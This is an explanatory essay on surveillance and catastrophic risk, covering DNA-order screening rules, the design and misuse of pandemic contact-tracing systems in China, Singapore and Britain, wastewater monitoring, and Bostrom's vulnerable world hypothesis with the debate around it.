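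Under the new American policy, verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns that they can't resolve. This spares researchers a blacklist shared among companies, but it involves the police earlier. If screeners reported every flag before anyone had checked the customer, most reports would probably concern legitimate work. NIST still has to standardise the timing and procedures for reporting, which will largely determine how many innocent researchers come to the FBI's attention.

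People also disagree about whether to keep records of old orders. Some leading protein designers want companies to keep coded records of what they make, so that investigators could trace the source of a dangerous molecule. Baum and colleagues suggest storing fingerprints and giving the keys to trusted parties, who would release them only after a catastrophe. Investigators could then search past orders for a hazard that nobody had recognised at the time. But the records would also cover innocent research, and somebody could later search them for another purpose. That risk would depend on who held the keys and what counted as a catastrophe.

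The funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It would keep some information about the screening from the public, so that a criminal can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. Random inspections also deter cheating through uncertainty. But withholding screening information makes it harder for legislators and honest customers to learn which companies are careless.

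### Machines in private laboratories

Benchtop synthesisers let laboratories make DNA in-house. Companies value them partly because no supplier sees their designs, so a machine that reported each job to an outsider would lose much of its value to them. Without such reports, however, no one outside the laboratory can tell what the machine has made.

The 2023 American guidance already recommended that manufacturers check for sequences of concern before synthesis, according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. Under the 2026 policy, a new machine will have to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. Limited offline use is allowed on conditions set by NIST. Manufacturers, as well as DNA companies, can be responsible for keeping the records for eight years.

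SecureDNA offers a possible compromise, because a small computer costing about $50 can send fingerprints of a sequence from the machine while the sequence itself stays in the laboratory. The central system would still record which machine sent the request and how many matches resulted, so a laboratory that wanted no outside record would have to accept at least this one.

The policy applies only to newly sold machines. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out in 王's report that many machines are already in use, and that the policy encourages trade-ins and buybacks but does not require them. To cover those machines, officials would have had to find their owners and alter equipment in private laboratories, which is much more intrusive than setting conditions on a sale.

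### Laboratories that do not fit the form

Customer checks work best for someone at a large Western university with an official email address and a biosafety office. DNA companies told Carter and colleagues that in parts of sub-Saharan Africa, genuine scientists at well-known universities often use personal email accounts instead of official ones. Watchlists can produce false matches between people with similar names, especially when the names come from languages that don't use the Latin alphabet.

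IBBIS had this problem with its own forms. In an early draft, it asked every established life-sciences institution for a formal approval signature. Reviewers replied that some highly reputable laboratories, including some that receive money from the Institut Pasteur and the vaccine funder CEPI, have no such approval process. IBBIS now accepts other evidence, such as proof that the institution legally exists and provides biosafety training. This is fairer, but staff at the DNA company have to judge more kinds of document.

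Customers' explanations don't always help, since many write only "research purposes". At an IBBIS workshop, a participant with a doctorate in biomedical engineering struggled to assess flagged orders involving several unfamiliar organisms. AI may reduce the cost of this work. Acelas and colleagues found that leading models with access to publication and sanctions databases could match human experts' accuracy at about a tenth of the cost. But a model that relies on publications will find less evidence for a new company or community laboratory, even an honest one.

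SecureDNA's certificates could spare researchers repeated questions once somebody has approved their laboratory. In the design, the foundation authorises national biosafety authorities, which authorise local officers. A laboratory without a local officer could pay a commercial service to vet it. The American policy creates a problem for large institutions, because one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Kevin Esvelt, one of SecureDNA's designers, expects the policy to create an enormous amount of extra work for their biosafety officers.

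## Pandemic tracing: health data put to other uses

Companies that screen DNA orders check only people who buy DNA, but during the Covid-19 pandemic governments monitored whole populations, because anyone could carry the virus without knowing it. Contact tracing means finding the people an infected person has been near, so that they can isolate before they infect others. Health workers usually do this by interviewing patients. But Troncoso, Payer and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing*, noted that about half of Covid-19 transmission happened before symptoms appeared, so interviews were often too slow. Patients also can't name strangers who sat near them on a bus.

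Phones could help with both problems, but governments used them in very different ways.

| | China's health codes | Singapore's TraceTogether | DP-3T and the Apple-Google system |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What did it collect?** | Names, ID numbers, travel, phone location, test results | Which users had been close together, plus their phone and ID numbers | Random codes from nearby phones |
| **Where did the data sit?** | Government databases | On the user's device, then with the health ministry after a positive test | On the phone, apart from codes that infected users chose to publish |
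| **Who could read it?** | Local authorities, and it was unclear who else | Authorised health officials, and police in criminal investigations | Anyone could read the published codes, but no authority received the contact records |

### China's health codes

From early 2020, people in China got a coloured code through everyday apps such as WeChat and Alipay. A green code allowed them into shopping malls, hospitals and airports, yellow meant possible exposure, and red meant infection or close contact with a case. *China's COVID Apps* (Zhong, 2022) reports that users registered with their real names and national ID numbers and entered their travel for the previous 14 days. Health, transport and customs authorities supplied further data. A related "itinerary code" used the phone masts of the three state-owned telecom companies to record where people had been.

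It was hard to find out who saw this data. The technology companies told Fortune (2020) that they only hosted the software, had no access to the data and did not know how local governments assigned the colours. A developer told the South China Morning Post that the location data came mainly from local police departments (*The colour-coded Covid app that's become part of life in China*). Data also seems to have gone to the police. Privacy International's *China* summarises a New York Times analysis of the Alipay version, which found code labelled "reportInfoAndLocationToPolice" that sent the user's location and an identifying number to a server.

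Chinese regulators said in early 2020 that nobody should use personal information collected for the pandemic response for other purposes. Officials in Henan province broke that rule two years later.

### Red codes for bank customers

In April 2022 four rural banks in Henan closed their online services and then refused withdrawals at the counter. Customers began travelling to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their savings. In June, several told Luo (2022) that their health codes were green when they left home but turned red when they scanned in at Zhengzhou's main railway station. The red codes prevented them from moving about freely or protesting.

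After the story made national news, the city's disciplinary authorities investigated. China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reported that officials had given red codes to 1,317 bank customers. Of these, 446 had come to Henan and scanned a code at a venue. The other 871 were outside the province, and Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* explains that they had scanned a Zhengzhou code from home.

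Feng Xianbin, who headed a department of the city's epidemic control centre, and his deputy, Zhang Linlin, made the decision. Feng was also a senior official in the Communist Party commission responsible for political and legal affairs. They had two officials and a manager at the city's data company carry it out. Feng lost his Party and government posts, Zhang received a serious warning and a demotion, and the other three received demerits. A Shanghai lawyer told Sixth Tone that these were only internal Party punishments. China Daily reported that the authorities also applied the state's law on discipline for public officials, but neither account mentions criminal charges.

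The investigators did not explain how the officials had obtained the banks' customer lists. Sixth Tone reported in July that customers were still getting red codes.

Feng and his colleagues needed only a list of names and someone who could change the colour of a person's health code. They did not have to read medical records or track phones, so stricter privacy rules for the health data would not have stopped them. The system was easy to repurpose because it controlled people's movements as well as estimating their risk of infection, and local officials could operate the controls.

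The abuse was discovered quickly because a red code is visible to the person who gets it. If the officials had merely followed the protesters through location data, the protesters might never have found out. Critics also had little freedom to object. When Lao Dongyan, a law professor in Beijing, warned online that linking health codes to facial recognition and transport records would make it easy to track individuals, her post disappeared within a day, according to Zhong.

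### Singapore's broken assurance

Singapore launched TraceTogether in March 2020 as a voluntary app. It used Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, to record which other users had been nearby. The phone encrypted these records and deleted them after 25 days. If a user tested positive, the records went to the health ministry, whose contact tracers used them to find people who might need to quarantine. The government later handed out small tokens that did the same job, partly because the app worked badly on iPhones.

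The minister in charge, Vivian Balakrishnan, assured Parliament that "this data is only used for contact tracing" (*TraceTogether Programme*, 2020). Smart Nation's *Digital tools for effective contact tracing*, an official annex from the same year, contains the same promise in a heading.

The promise was wrong. On 4 January 2021 an MP asked whether the police could use the data. Desmond Tan, a junior home affairs minister, answered that they could, because the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) let them obtain any data for a criminal investigation (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). The next day Balakrishnan admitted, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier" (Balakrishnan, 2021, *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*). By then 78 per cent of residents had joined TraceTogether.

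Balakrishnan's explanation is plausible. The police power predated the app and also covered bank and phone records, so nobody had to decide to widen TraceTogether's purpose. But Sylvia Lim, an opposition MP, asked why for months nobody else in government had corrected the assurances.

The government acknowledged its error and rushed through a law in February 2021. The Parliament of Singapore's *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021) restricted public agencies to using the personal data for contact tracing, except that police could also use it in cases involving seven categories of serious offence, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping, rape and drug offences punishable by death. The limits overrode every other law, and only Parliament could lengthen the list. An official who misused the data faced a fine of up to S$20,000, two years in prison, or both. The law also covered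 SafeEntry. Balakrishnan had stressed that TraceTogether did not record location, but this separate system logged people's visits to shops and workplaces.

In the debate on the bill, Lim (2021) pointed out that Australia had barred its police from using such data altogether. She also found the categories loose, since the last covered serious sexual assault "such as" rape. Replying for the government, Tan (2021) said police had asked for TraceTogether data only once, after a murder in May 2020, and had obtained nothing useful because the suspect had not installed the app. The gain was small when weighed against a public promise, though Tan argued that the data might one day help stop a terrorist attack.

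The official figures do not show people abandoning the programme. Participation had passed 80 per cent by 1 February, according to *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), from Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI. However, that figure counts everyone who had ever downloaded the app or collected a token, so it would not reveal people who later stopped using them.

The government eventually shut the system down. MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024) reports that the government had deleted all the personal tracing data except data from the murder case, which police will keep indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction.

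### How DP-3T avoided a central list

TraceTogether's central server issued the temporary codes that each phone broadcast, and could link those codes to the phone's user. In DP-3T, a protocol that Troncoso and colleagues published in April 2020, the phone itself generated and matched the codes. Its simplest version works as follows.

1. **Making a daily seed.** Each phone starts with a random secret number, the seed. Every day it computes a new one from the last, SKₜ = H(SKₜ₋₁). H is a one-way function, so anyone who has Monday's seed can work out Tuesday's but not Sunday's.
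2. **Broadcasting.** The phone turns the day's seed into a batch of random-looking codes and broadcasts them by Bluetooth in a shuffled order. If it changes codes every 15 minutes, it needs 96 a day. A stranger can't tell that two of these codes came from the same phone.
3. **Recording.** Nearby phones store the codes they receive, with the date and the signal strength, which gives a rough idea of distance. They delete them after 14 days.
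4. **Reporting.** A user who tests positive can choose to upload the seed from the first day they were infectious. The phone then picks a completely new seed, so nobody can use the old one to follow the user afterwards.
5. **Matching.** Every phone downloads the published seeds, regenerates the codes and compares them with those it has stored. If it finds enough close or lengthy contact, it warns its owner.

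The server never receives a list of contacts. Police who seized the server would get the seeds of people who had reported an infection, which every phone downloads anyway. Each phone keeps its own recent seeds and the codes it has received, so investigators who unlocked two suspects' phones could in principle check whether the phones had been close together. But they could not start with one suspect and list everyone that person had met, as they could with a central system.

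Apple and Google built a similar system into their phones. *Dependability Engineering in Isabelle* (2021) describes it as adopting DP-3T's core principles. The main difference from the version above is that each phone picks a new random seed every day, so someone who sees an infected user's published seeds can't link one day's codes to the next by calculation alone.

The decentralised design also exposes details about infected people that a central server can hide from other users. Somebody who set up Bluetooth receivers around a town could record codes and later use a published seed to trace where an infected person had been. A nosy neighbour with a modified app could work out exactly when they had met an infected person, and guess who it was. DP-3T therefore protected people better than TraceTogether against governments, but somewhat less well against technically skilled neighbours. A government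 can do far more with a whole population's contacts than a neighbour can do with one diagnosis, which is a strong argument for DP-3T.

### Did the private version work?

In September 2020, the National Health Service (NHS) launched an app for England and Wales that used the Apple-Google system. Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues estimated in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (2023) that the app's contact tracing prevented about 1 million cases (plausible range 450,000 to 1.4 million) and 9,600 deaths (4,600 to 13,000) in its first year.

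"The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app" estimates the number of cases prevented by multiplying five quantities: the number of people the app notified, the share who were infected, how much of their infectious period remained, how far they reduced risky contacts, and how many later cases each would have led to. Suppose the app notifies 1,000 people and 6 per cent of them, or 60 people, are infected. If half of their infectious period remains and they cut risky contacts by 60 per cent, the app prevents as much transmission as 60 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 18 infected people would have caused. If each would have started a chain of eight cases, the app prevents 144 cases. The 6 and 60 per cent are in line with the study's figures for late 2020, and the other numbers are invented.

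The weakest quantity in Kendall and colleagues' estimate is the reduction in contacts. They had little data on whether people followed the app's instructions, so they assumed a 60 per cent reduction at first and 40 per cent once the Delta variant arrived. The wide range around their estimate mostly reflects that guess. They also assumed that the government would have imposed the same lockdowns without the app. They were not entirely independent, since some of them worked for the UK Health Security Agency, which ran the app, or for Zühlke, an engineering company that helped build it.

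Other evidence suggests that the app was useful. On 29 October 2020 a settings change nearly tripled the number of notifications per case, and the estimated benefit rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. Recently notified users' odds of testing positive were also at least 2.4 times those of other users, peaking at 77 times in May 2021. The app therefore seems likely to have prevented hundreds of thousands of cases, even if the figure of 1 million is uncertain.

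The app also burdened the people it notified. It sent about 7 million notifications, or roughly seven for each case it is estimated to have prevented, and for most of the year recipients were told to isolate. When notifications surged in the summer of 2021, the press called it a "pingdemic", and the number of people using the contact tracing function fell from 13.9 million to 10.6 million by late September.

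### What health officials could not learn

Some health officials wanted apps to do more than warn users. Britain's first app, which the NHS tested on the Isle of Wight in May 2020, sent contact records to a central server. Its backers argued that the records would help officials find outbreaks and improve the app's estimates of risk. The app had trouble detecting iPhones, and the government switched to the Apple-Google system in June. Singapore decided against that system the same month, according to a timeline from Singapore Management University. Balakrishnan had told Parliament that contact tracing ultimately depends on human judgement, and the Apple-Google system gave human tracers no contact records to assess.

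The complaint had merit. Kendall and colleagues say that the "anonymised, aggregated and minimal nature" of the data limited their analysis. The app did not record whether people were infected when it notified them. Nobody could tell how many contacts both the app and human tracers had found, or whether several positive tests came from the same person.

Troncoso and colleagues had deliberately left research out of DP-3T's aims. They thought it was the wrong time to combine an untested technology with a search for new epidemiological findings, and pointed out that Bluetooth records cannot establish who infected whom. Researchers can get some of the missing information from a sample of the population. Britain's statistics office tested a random sample of households throughout the pandemic, and a similar sample of volunteers could have shared their app data without exposing everybody else's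 contacts.

Collecting more data did not guarantee a better evaluation, either. In May 2026 an MP asked Singapore's Ministry of Health (MOH) how many cases TraceTogether had found that ordinary tracing would have missed. *Assessing TraceTogether's Contribution to COVID-19 Contact Tracing* (2026), MOH's reply, said that the ministry had deleted the records and no longer had detailed data. The ministry could say only that it had issued about 600,000 quarantine orders with some help from TraceTogether, and that the programme had cost about S$180 million. The 2021 law required officials to delete data that identified people, but allowed them to produce anonymous statistics first.

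### Testing sewage instead of people

Health authorities can also monitor a population by testing its sewage, which asks nothing of its members. Infected people shed traces of many viruses into the sewers, often before they feel ill. A laboratory can test a sample from a treatment plant for a known virus, or sequence all the genetic material in it to look for unfamiliar pathogens. Sequencing is more expensive, but it could detect an engineered pathogen that nobody had thought to test for.

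The United States set up a national wastewater programme in September 2020. A European Union directive that came into force in January 2025 requires member states' health and water authorities to decide together which threats to look for in sewage. It will also require regular tests for antibiotic resistance in larger towns.

A sample from a city sewage plant mixes waste from many thousands of people, so it can show that a virus is spreading, but contact tracers still have to find the people to isolate. Results become less anonymous as the area sampled gets smaller. In August 2020 the University of Arizona found the virus in sewage from a student residence, tested all 311 people who lived or worked there, and identified two who were infected without symptoms. That was good public health work, but police could use the same method to look for drugs in one building's sewage. European researchers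 already use wastewater to estimate drug use in whole cities.

Sequencing everything in a sample raises a further concern, because some of the DNA is human. In 2008 geneticists showed that they could detect a person's DNA in a laboratory mixture when it made up less than 0.1 per cent of the total, if they already had that person's genetic profile. One resident of a city of 100,000 contributes about 0.001 per cent of the human DNA in its sewage, and sewage damages DNA, so identifying that person would be very difficult. One person in a residence of 300 contributes about 0.3 per cent, so identification is a more realistic risk there.

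Laboratories can reduce the risk by sampling only at large plants and by having software discard human sequences before anyone stores or shares the data. Residents have to trust laboratories to do this, because they cannot opt out of the sampling. But even a laboratory that ignored these precautions would have no names, movements or contacts to hand over, and it could not stop anyone from travelling.

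## Bostrom's proposal to watch everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom asks what governments would have to do if almost anyone could destroy a city. He describes a system that would film every person on Earth all day to stop the very few who tried.

### Easy nukes

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck.

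Bostrom's main example begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that it had only taken an electric current sent through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could have asked other physicists to keep quiet, but to persuade them he would have had to tell them why. If the government had closed the physics departments, the dismissed physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. The police could have confiscated glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some. Even in his optimistic version, Bostrom expects that many cities would have been lost and that governments would have resorted to informants, police raids and on-the-spot executions.

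Bostrom generalises from this to the vulnerable world hypothesis, which is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing even the most unpopular crimes, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. "Devastation" means killing at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

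Mass surveillance mainly addresses the vulnerability that arises when destruction becomes too easy for individuals or small groups. It would do much less about a weapon that rewards whichever government strikes first, where the remedy is cooperation between states. The point at which destruction becomes too easy depends on how much damage it would do. Civilisation would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but Bostrom thinks it would probably fall within a few years if the same five people could make a pathogen that killed billions.

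### The people nobody can deter

Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. Their motives might include ideology, revenge, delusion or a wish to see what would happen. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this, though he offers no data for that figure. In a world of 8 billion people, one in a million is 8,000.

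Threats of punishment don't deter someone who is willing to die, even if the police are certain to catch them afterwards. Making people less hateful would also have a limited effect. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. Suppose, for illustration, that devastating civilisation could take anywhere from one attacker to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Reducing the attackers from 8,000 to 4,000 helps only if the number needed lies between those two figures. The chance of that is log₁₀(2) ÷ 4, or about 8 per cent.

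Controlling materials works for uranium because uranium is scarce, but it would fail if the ingredients were as common as glass. Secrecy only delays the danger, since somebody else can make the same discovery. The remaining option is to catch people while they are still preparing.

### The freedom tag

In the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a "freedom officer" in a monitoring station. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings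 and vehicles. Encrypting messages would not hide them, because the cameras would record what people typed. Bostrom explains in a footnote that he chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of everything such a system could do.

The design includes privacy protections. Software blurs intimate body parts, and it can hide faces and name tags until they are needed for an investigation. AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. In one variant, 100 randomly chosen citizens view an anonymised clip, and the authorities receive the full version only if at least ten of the citizens think it should be investigated.

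These measures borrow from structured transparency, and most footage would never reach a human. The system would still be surveillance, because it would be an open-ended search for suspicious activity by anyone, anywhere. Unlike Bentham's prisoners, people wearing the tag would know for certain that they were always being watched.

Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of its economic output if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year. For 8 billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He assumes the $140 price rather than estimating what the equipment and officers would cost. He adds that at this price the system would plausibly save money overall, because it could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes. That saving assumes that governments use the system for ordinary policing from the start, but his argument about black balls supports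 only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns.

### How well it would have to work

Two illustrations show how demanding the task is. Both assume that one person in a million is dangerous.

In the first, the tags cover 99 per cent of the world's 8 billion people. The other 80 million include about 80 dangerous people. The system would have prevented most of the damage if each of them could destroy one city, but it would have failed if any one of them could kill billions. For a 95 per cent chance that no dangerous person was unwatched, governments could leave only about 50,000 people without tags. Even that figure assumes that dangerous people are no better than anyone else at avoiding the tag. So small a margin explains why Bostrom says that, faced with a pathogen of this kind, the world could not accept even one state refusing to monitor its citizens, including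 a state whose constitution protects privacy.

In the second illustration, the software wrongly flags one person in 1,000, or 8 million innocent people. Even if it also catches all 8,000 real threats, only about one flagged person in 1,000 is dangerous.

An officer could clear most flagged people with a question. Suppose the software made 8 million mistakes every day and each took 15 minutes to resolve. That would occupy 250,000 officers on eight-hour shifts, which is a manageable number for the whole world. The harder cases are people whose explanations don't satisfy the officer. Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing 100 innocent people for every real plotter. The software in this example flags 1,000 innocent people for every plotter, so officers would have to clear at least 90% of them to reach that ratio.

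Bostrom says that whether an attack can be intercepted depends on how long it takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether anyone can distinguish them from behaviour that nobody wants to ban. Making everyone wear a camera around their neck helps little if a deadly experiment looks like an ordinary one.

### What Bostrom does and doesn't claim

After Bostrom gave a TED talk on the subject in April 2019, the Oxford student newspaper *Cherwell* ran the story under the headline "Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor". He told the newspaper that his work "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He also conceded to Chris Anderson, the head of TED, that there were "huge downsides and indeed massive risks".

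Bostrom argues that if the hypothesis is true, the world can protect itself against black balls in general only with extremely effective preventive policing and effective global governance. That is a reason to develop both, and its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He explicitly does not judge whether this reason outweighs the reasons against. He acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people afraid to say anything unconventional. A world government could also become a single point of failure.

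Some readers wrongly thought Bostrom was recommending the Panopticon, but the paper is easy to misread that way. In its summary for policymakers, he writes that a general capacity to deal with such inventions would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", and he does not mention the drawbacks. The first practical steps he suggests are much milder. They include background checks in some laboratories, better tracking of key equipment and stricter checks on biotech customers, which is roughly what DNA companies now do.

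### Building it before anyone needs it

Bostrom argues that if governments wait for a black ball to appear before building the Panopticon, they may not have time. A laboratory could publish a result one week, and a blogger could explain the next week how anyone might use it to cause mass destruction. Governments might then have days or hours to act, but the Panopticon would take years to build. Bostrom also doubts that a clear danger guarantees action, since decades of fear during the Cold War produced only limited nuclear disarmament.

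Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. Since the warning might be so short, people would presumably need to have the tags already. Officers would also need to know what to look for, and telling hundreds of thousands of them could spread the dangerous recipe.

Bostrom quotes an objection to this plan from Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Sanchez was criticizing the US National Security Agency's bulk collection of metadata in a June 2013 post, which Salon's *Turnkey totalitarianism* (2013) praised. He imagined compulsory cameras in every home that officials switched on only with a warrant and used scrupulously for years. He warned that such a system "would be difficult to dismantle, and prove too potent a tool of control" if the wrong people took it over. China's health codes were a small example of this danger,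 since it took only five people in Zhengzhou to turn them against bank customers.

Bostrom accepts that a standby system would make oppression more likely, and gives three replies. Designers could require several independent bodies to agree before the system could run. A careful project started in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one started in a panic. And even if the risk of totalitarianism rose overall, the increase might be worth accepting in exchange for protection against black balls.

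The second reply is the most persuasive, because governments do take extreme measures after disasters. But once the system was built, whoever held power during the next panic could use it. Requiring several bodies to agree would protect against one rogue agency, but not against a government that controlled all of them. Bostrom notes that even if the system were not corrupted, others might copy it without its democratic safeguards.

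### The state that does the watching

Maxwell Tabarrok (2022) argues in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* that a global surveillance state might increase the risk of catastrophe. He sets aside the value of liberty in itself and considers only survival.

A state that has to prevent disasters indefinitely must first stay in power. It therefore has a reason to crush dissent and to block inventions, even harmless ones, that could strengthen its rivals. It also has a reason to seek out the most destructive technologies for itself. Bostrom mentions that a global institution might keep some nuclear weapons to deter anyone from breaking the rules. Even a government that has the power to solve a problem may not do so. Tabarrok points out that almost every country subsidises farming because the farmers who benefit are well organised, even though economists have long considered the subsidies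 wasteful.

Bostrom's defenders reply that he never said a powerful government would necessarily use its power well. They also suggest that very strong surveillance might be needed only for a dangerous period, until better defences exist. Tabarrok answers that nobody has a reliable way to take such powers back. His objection is strong, because a state could use the surveillance that exposes conspiracies to detect any attempt at reform.

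How much this counts against the Panopticon depends on the danger it is meant to prevent. States have repeatedly killed millions of their own citizens, whereas nobody has yet drawn a black ball. But Tabarrok concedes that no past massacre reached Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of humanity. Even a bad government might be the lesser danger if a black ball were certain to arrive, but it would be reckless to build the tools of a permanent dictatorship if that were only a remote possibility.

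Tabarrok instead proposes faster progress in many fields, to improve the odds that an antidote arrives alongside each dangerous invention. Cheap vaccines and better masks might stop an engineered virus without anyone watching the people who could make it. Critics of this idea point out that billions of people would still need to be vaccinated after a vaccine was invented, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Bostrom's defenders add that if masks or vaccines were enough, the virus would not be a black ball. That is true by definition, but it does not settle whether any technology is a black ball.

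### Whether there are enough dangerous people

Catherine Brewer, another critic, breaks the argument into four premises: the knowledge needed for a catastrophe will become available, the means will too, somebody will want to cause one, and universal surveillance is the best response.

On the third premise, Brewer distinguishes between people who use violence to get something and people who want destruction for its own sake. Governments can sometimes negotiate with the first group. The second is much smaller, and probably less competent and less well connected. Brewer also notes that it already seems possible to do terrible things and some people want to, yet catastrophes have not happened. Either causing one is harder than it looks, the people who want to are less capable, or existing precautions work better than people assume.

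Bostrom can answer that the hypothesis is about technologies much easier to use than today's, so the rarity of past attacks is weak evidence about them. He also cites Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. But al-Qaeda never obtained any, and Aum had to settle for a chemical attack that killed far fewer people than it might have. Both cases therefore support Brewer's point about competence as well as Bostrom's about motive.

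In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson responded to an early version of Bostrom's paper and to technologists who said that small groups were becoming more dangerous. He had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poisons, germs or computer hacking. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, whom Bostrom thanks for comments on the paper. Sandberg had compared weapons using a standard lethality index and found that nuclear weapons were about as lethal per dollar as the AK-47 rifle. The heavier weapons also needed large support teams, and he saw no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do.

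A trend line would not predict a black ball, which would be a sudden jump. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, a senior American officer who had taught physics and chemistry, insisted in 1945 that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains under a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would have no experience of fire, but once they understood the chemistry, one of them could make a little oxygen and a strong spark, and might burn everything. Nielsen made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example shows how a civilisation could overlook a simple way to destroy itself.

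Hanson's evidence still matters, because Bostrom's argument is only as strong as the hypothesis is probable, and the lack of a trend makes a black ball somewhat less likely to be close. Hanson also objects that Bostrom looks for new benefits of stronger government but says almost nothing about its dangers, on the grounds that they are well known. Anyone searching for overlooked benefits should also search for overlooked harms. Hanson also worries that extreme cases are a poor basis for policy, since for every unlikely disaster that would justify more government there may be another that would justify less.

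On the fourth premise, Brewer assumes the best case, a system that is global, democratic, almost perfect and run by good people. Even then, people might stop exploring unpopular ideas, and governments might neglect other defences because they trusted this one. Bostrom's defenders reply that these harms are small compared with the deaths of billions. Brewer agrees that surveillance could be worth it in some circumstances, but doubts that anyone could make the risk of tyranny low enough. A malicious person could also seek a job inside the system. If one person in a million is dangerous, a force of 5 million officers and technicians would contain about five such people, even if dangerous people were no more likely than others to apply.

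### Looking into the urn first

The astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls at random from an urn. Engineers build each technology on earlier ones, so what comes next is partly predictable. His paper *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes mapping the possible technologies and their connections, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, to find the black balls before anyone reaches them. Society could then avoid those branches instead of watching everyone afterwards. He compares this to taking a broken car to a mechanic, who can find the trouble without knowing every part in detail.

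Bostrom already recommends something similar, slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He notes that risk assessment reduces risk only if it leads to some other measure, and can increase risk by producing dangerous information. A detailed map of the easiest ways to destroy civilisation would be very dangerous. Ćirković concedes that his proposal could count as a form of Bostrom's risk assessment. The map would be most useful for technologies a few steps away, where experts can recognise a hazard without working out how to produce it, and least useful for surprises like the magnesium planet, where anyone who discovers the danger has already done most of the work of creating it.

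His second argument is that surveillance could create the people it is meant to stop. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Red Guards kill Ye's father during China's Cultural Revolution, and she comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade. If universal monitoring gradually became totalitarian, it might turn more people into enemies of civilisation, which would seem to justify more monitoring.

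Resentment would have to create a very large number of dangerous people to cancel out the benefit of monitoring. Suppose monitoring stops 99 per cent of 8,000 dangerous people and misses 80. If resentment doubled the number of dangerous people, monitoring would miss 160. Resentment would have to multiply the number a hundredfold before monitoring missed 8,000, as many as there were at first. But if a single person could use a technology to kill billions, 80 is already too many, and any increase makes a nearly impossible task harder. Ćirković reads Bostrom as proposing harsher measures only as the threat grows, and does not accuse him of wanting a totalitarian state.

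Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously, but doubts that any benefit would be worth living under the Panopticon and suspects there are other ways out. He asks whether someone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would suppress catastrophic risks while protecting people's freedom at least as well as today. He is encouraged that Apple seems to have done little harm, although it knows more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens. But Apple can't arrest anybody, as Nielsen partly acknowledges, and Bostrom's system would have to stop people by force. Nielsen leaves the design for later work, although he thinks outside oversight and divided control would obviously improve on most existing surveillance.

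### When nothing less would work

For universal monitoring to be the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe, a technology would need all of the following properties.

1. One person or a small group could use it, and even a few successful attacks would be intolerable.
2. The ingredients and equipment would be so common that no supplier, licence or inspection could keep them from dangerous people.
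3. The knowledge would spread, or others would soon rediscover it.
4. No vaccine, shelter or other defence could be ready in time.
5. The preparations would take long enough, and look different enough from ordinary life, for someone watching to step in.

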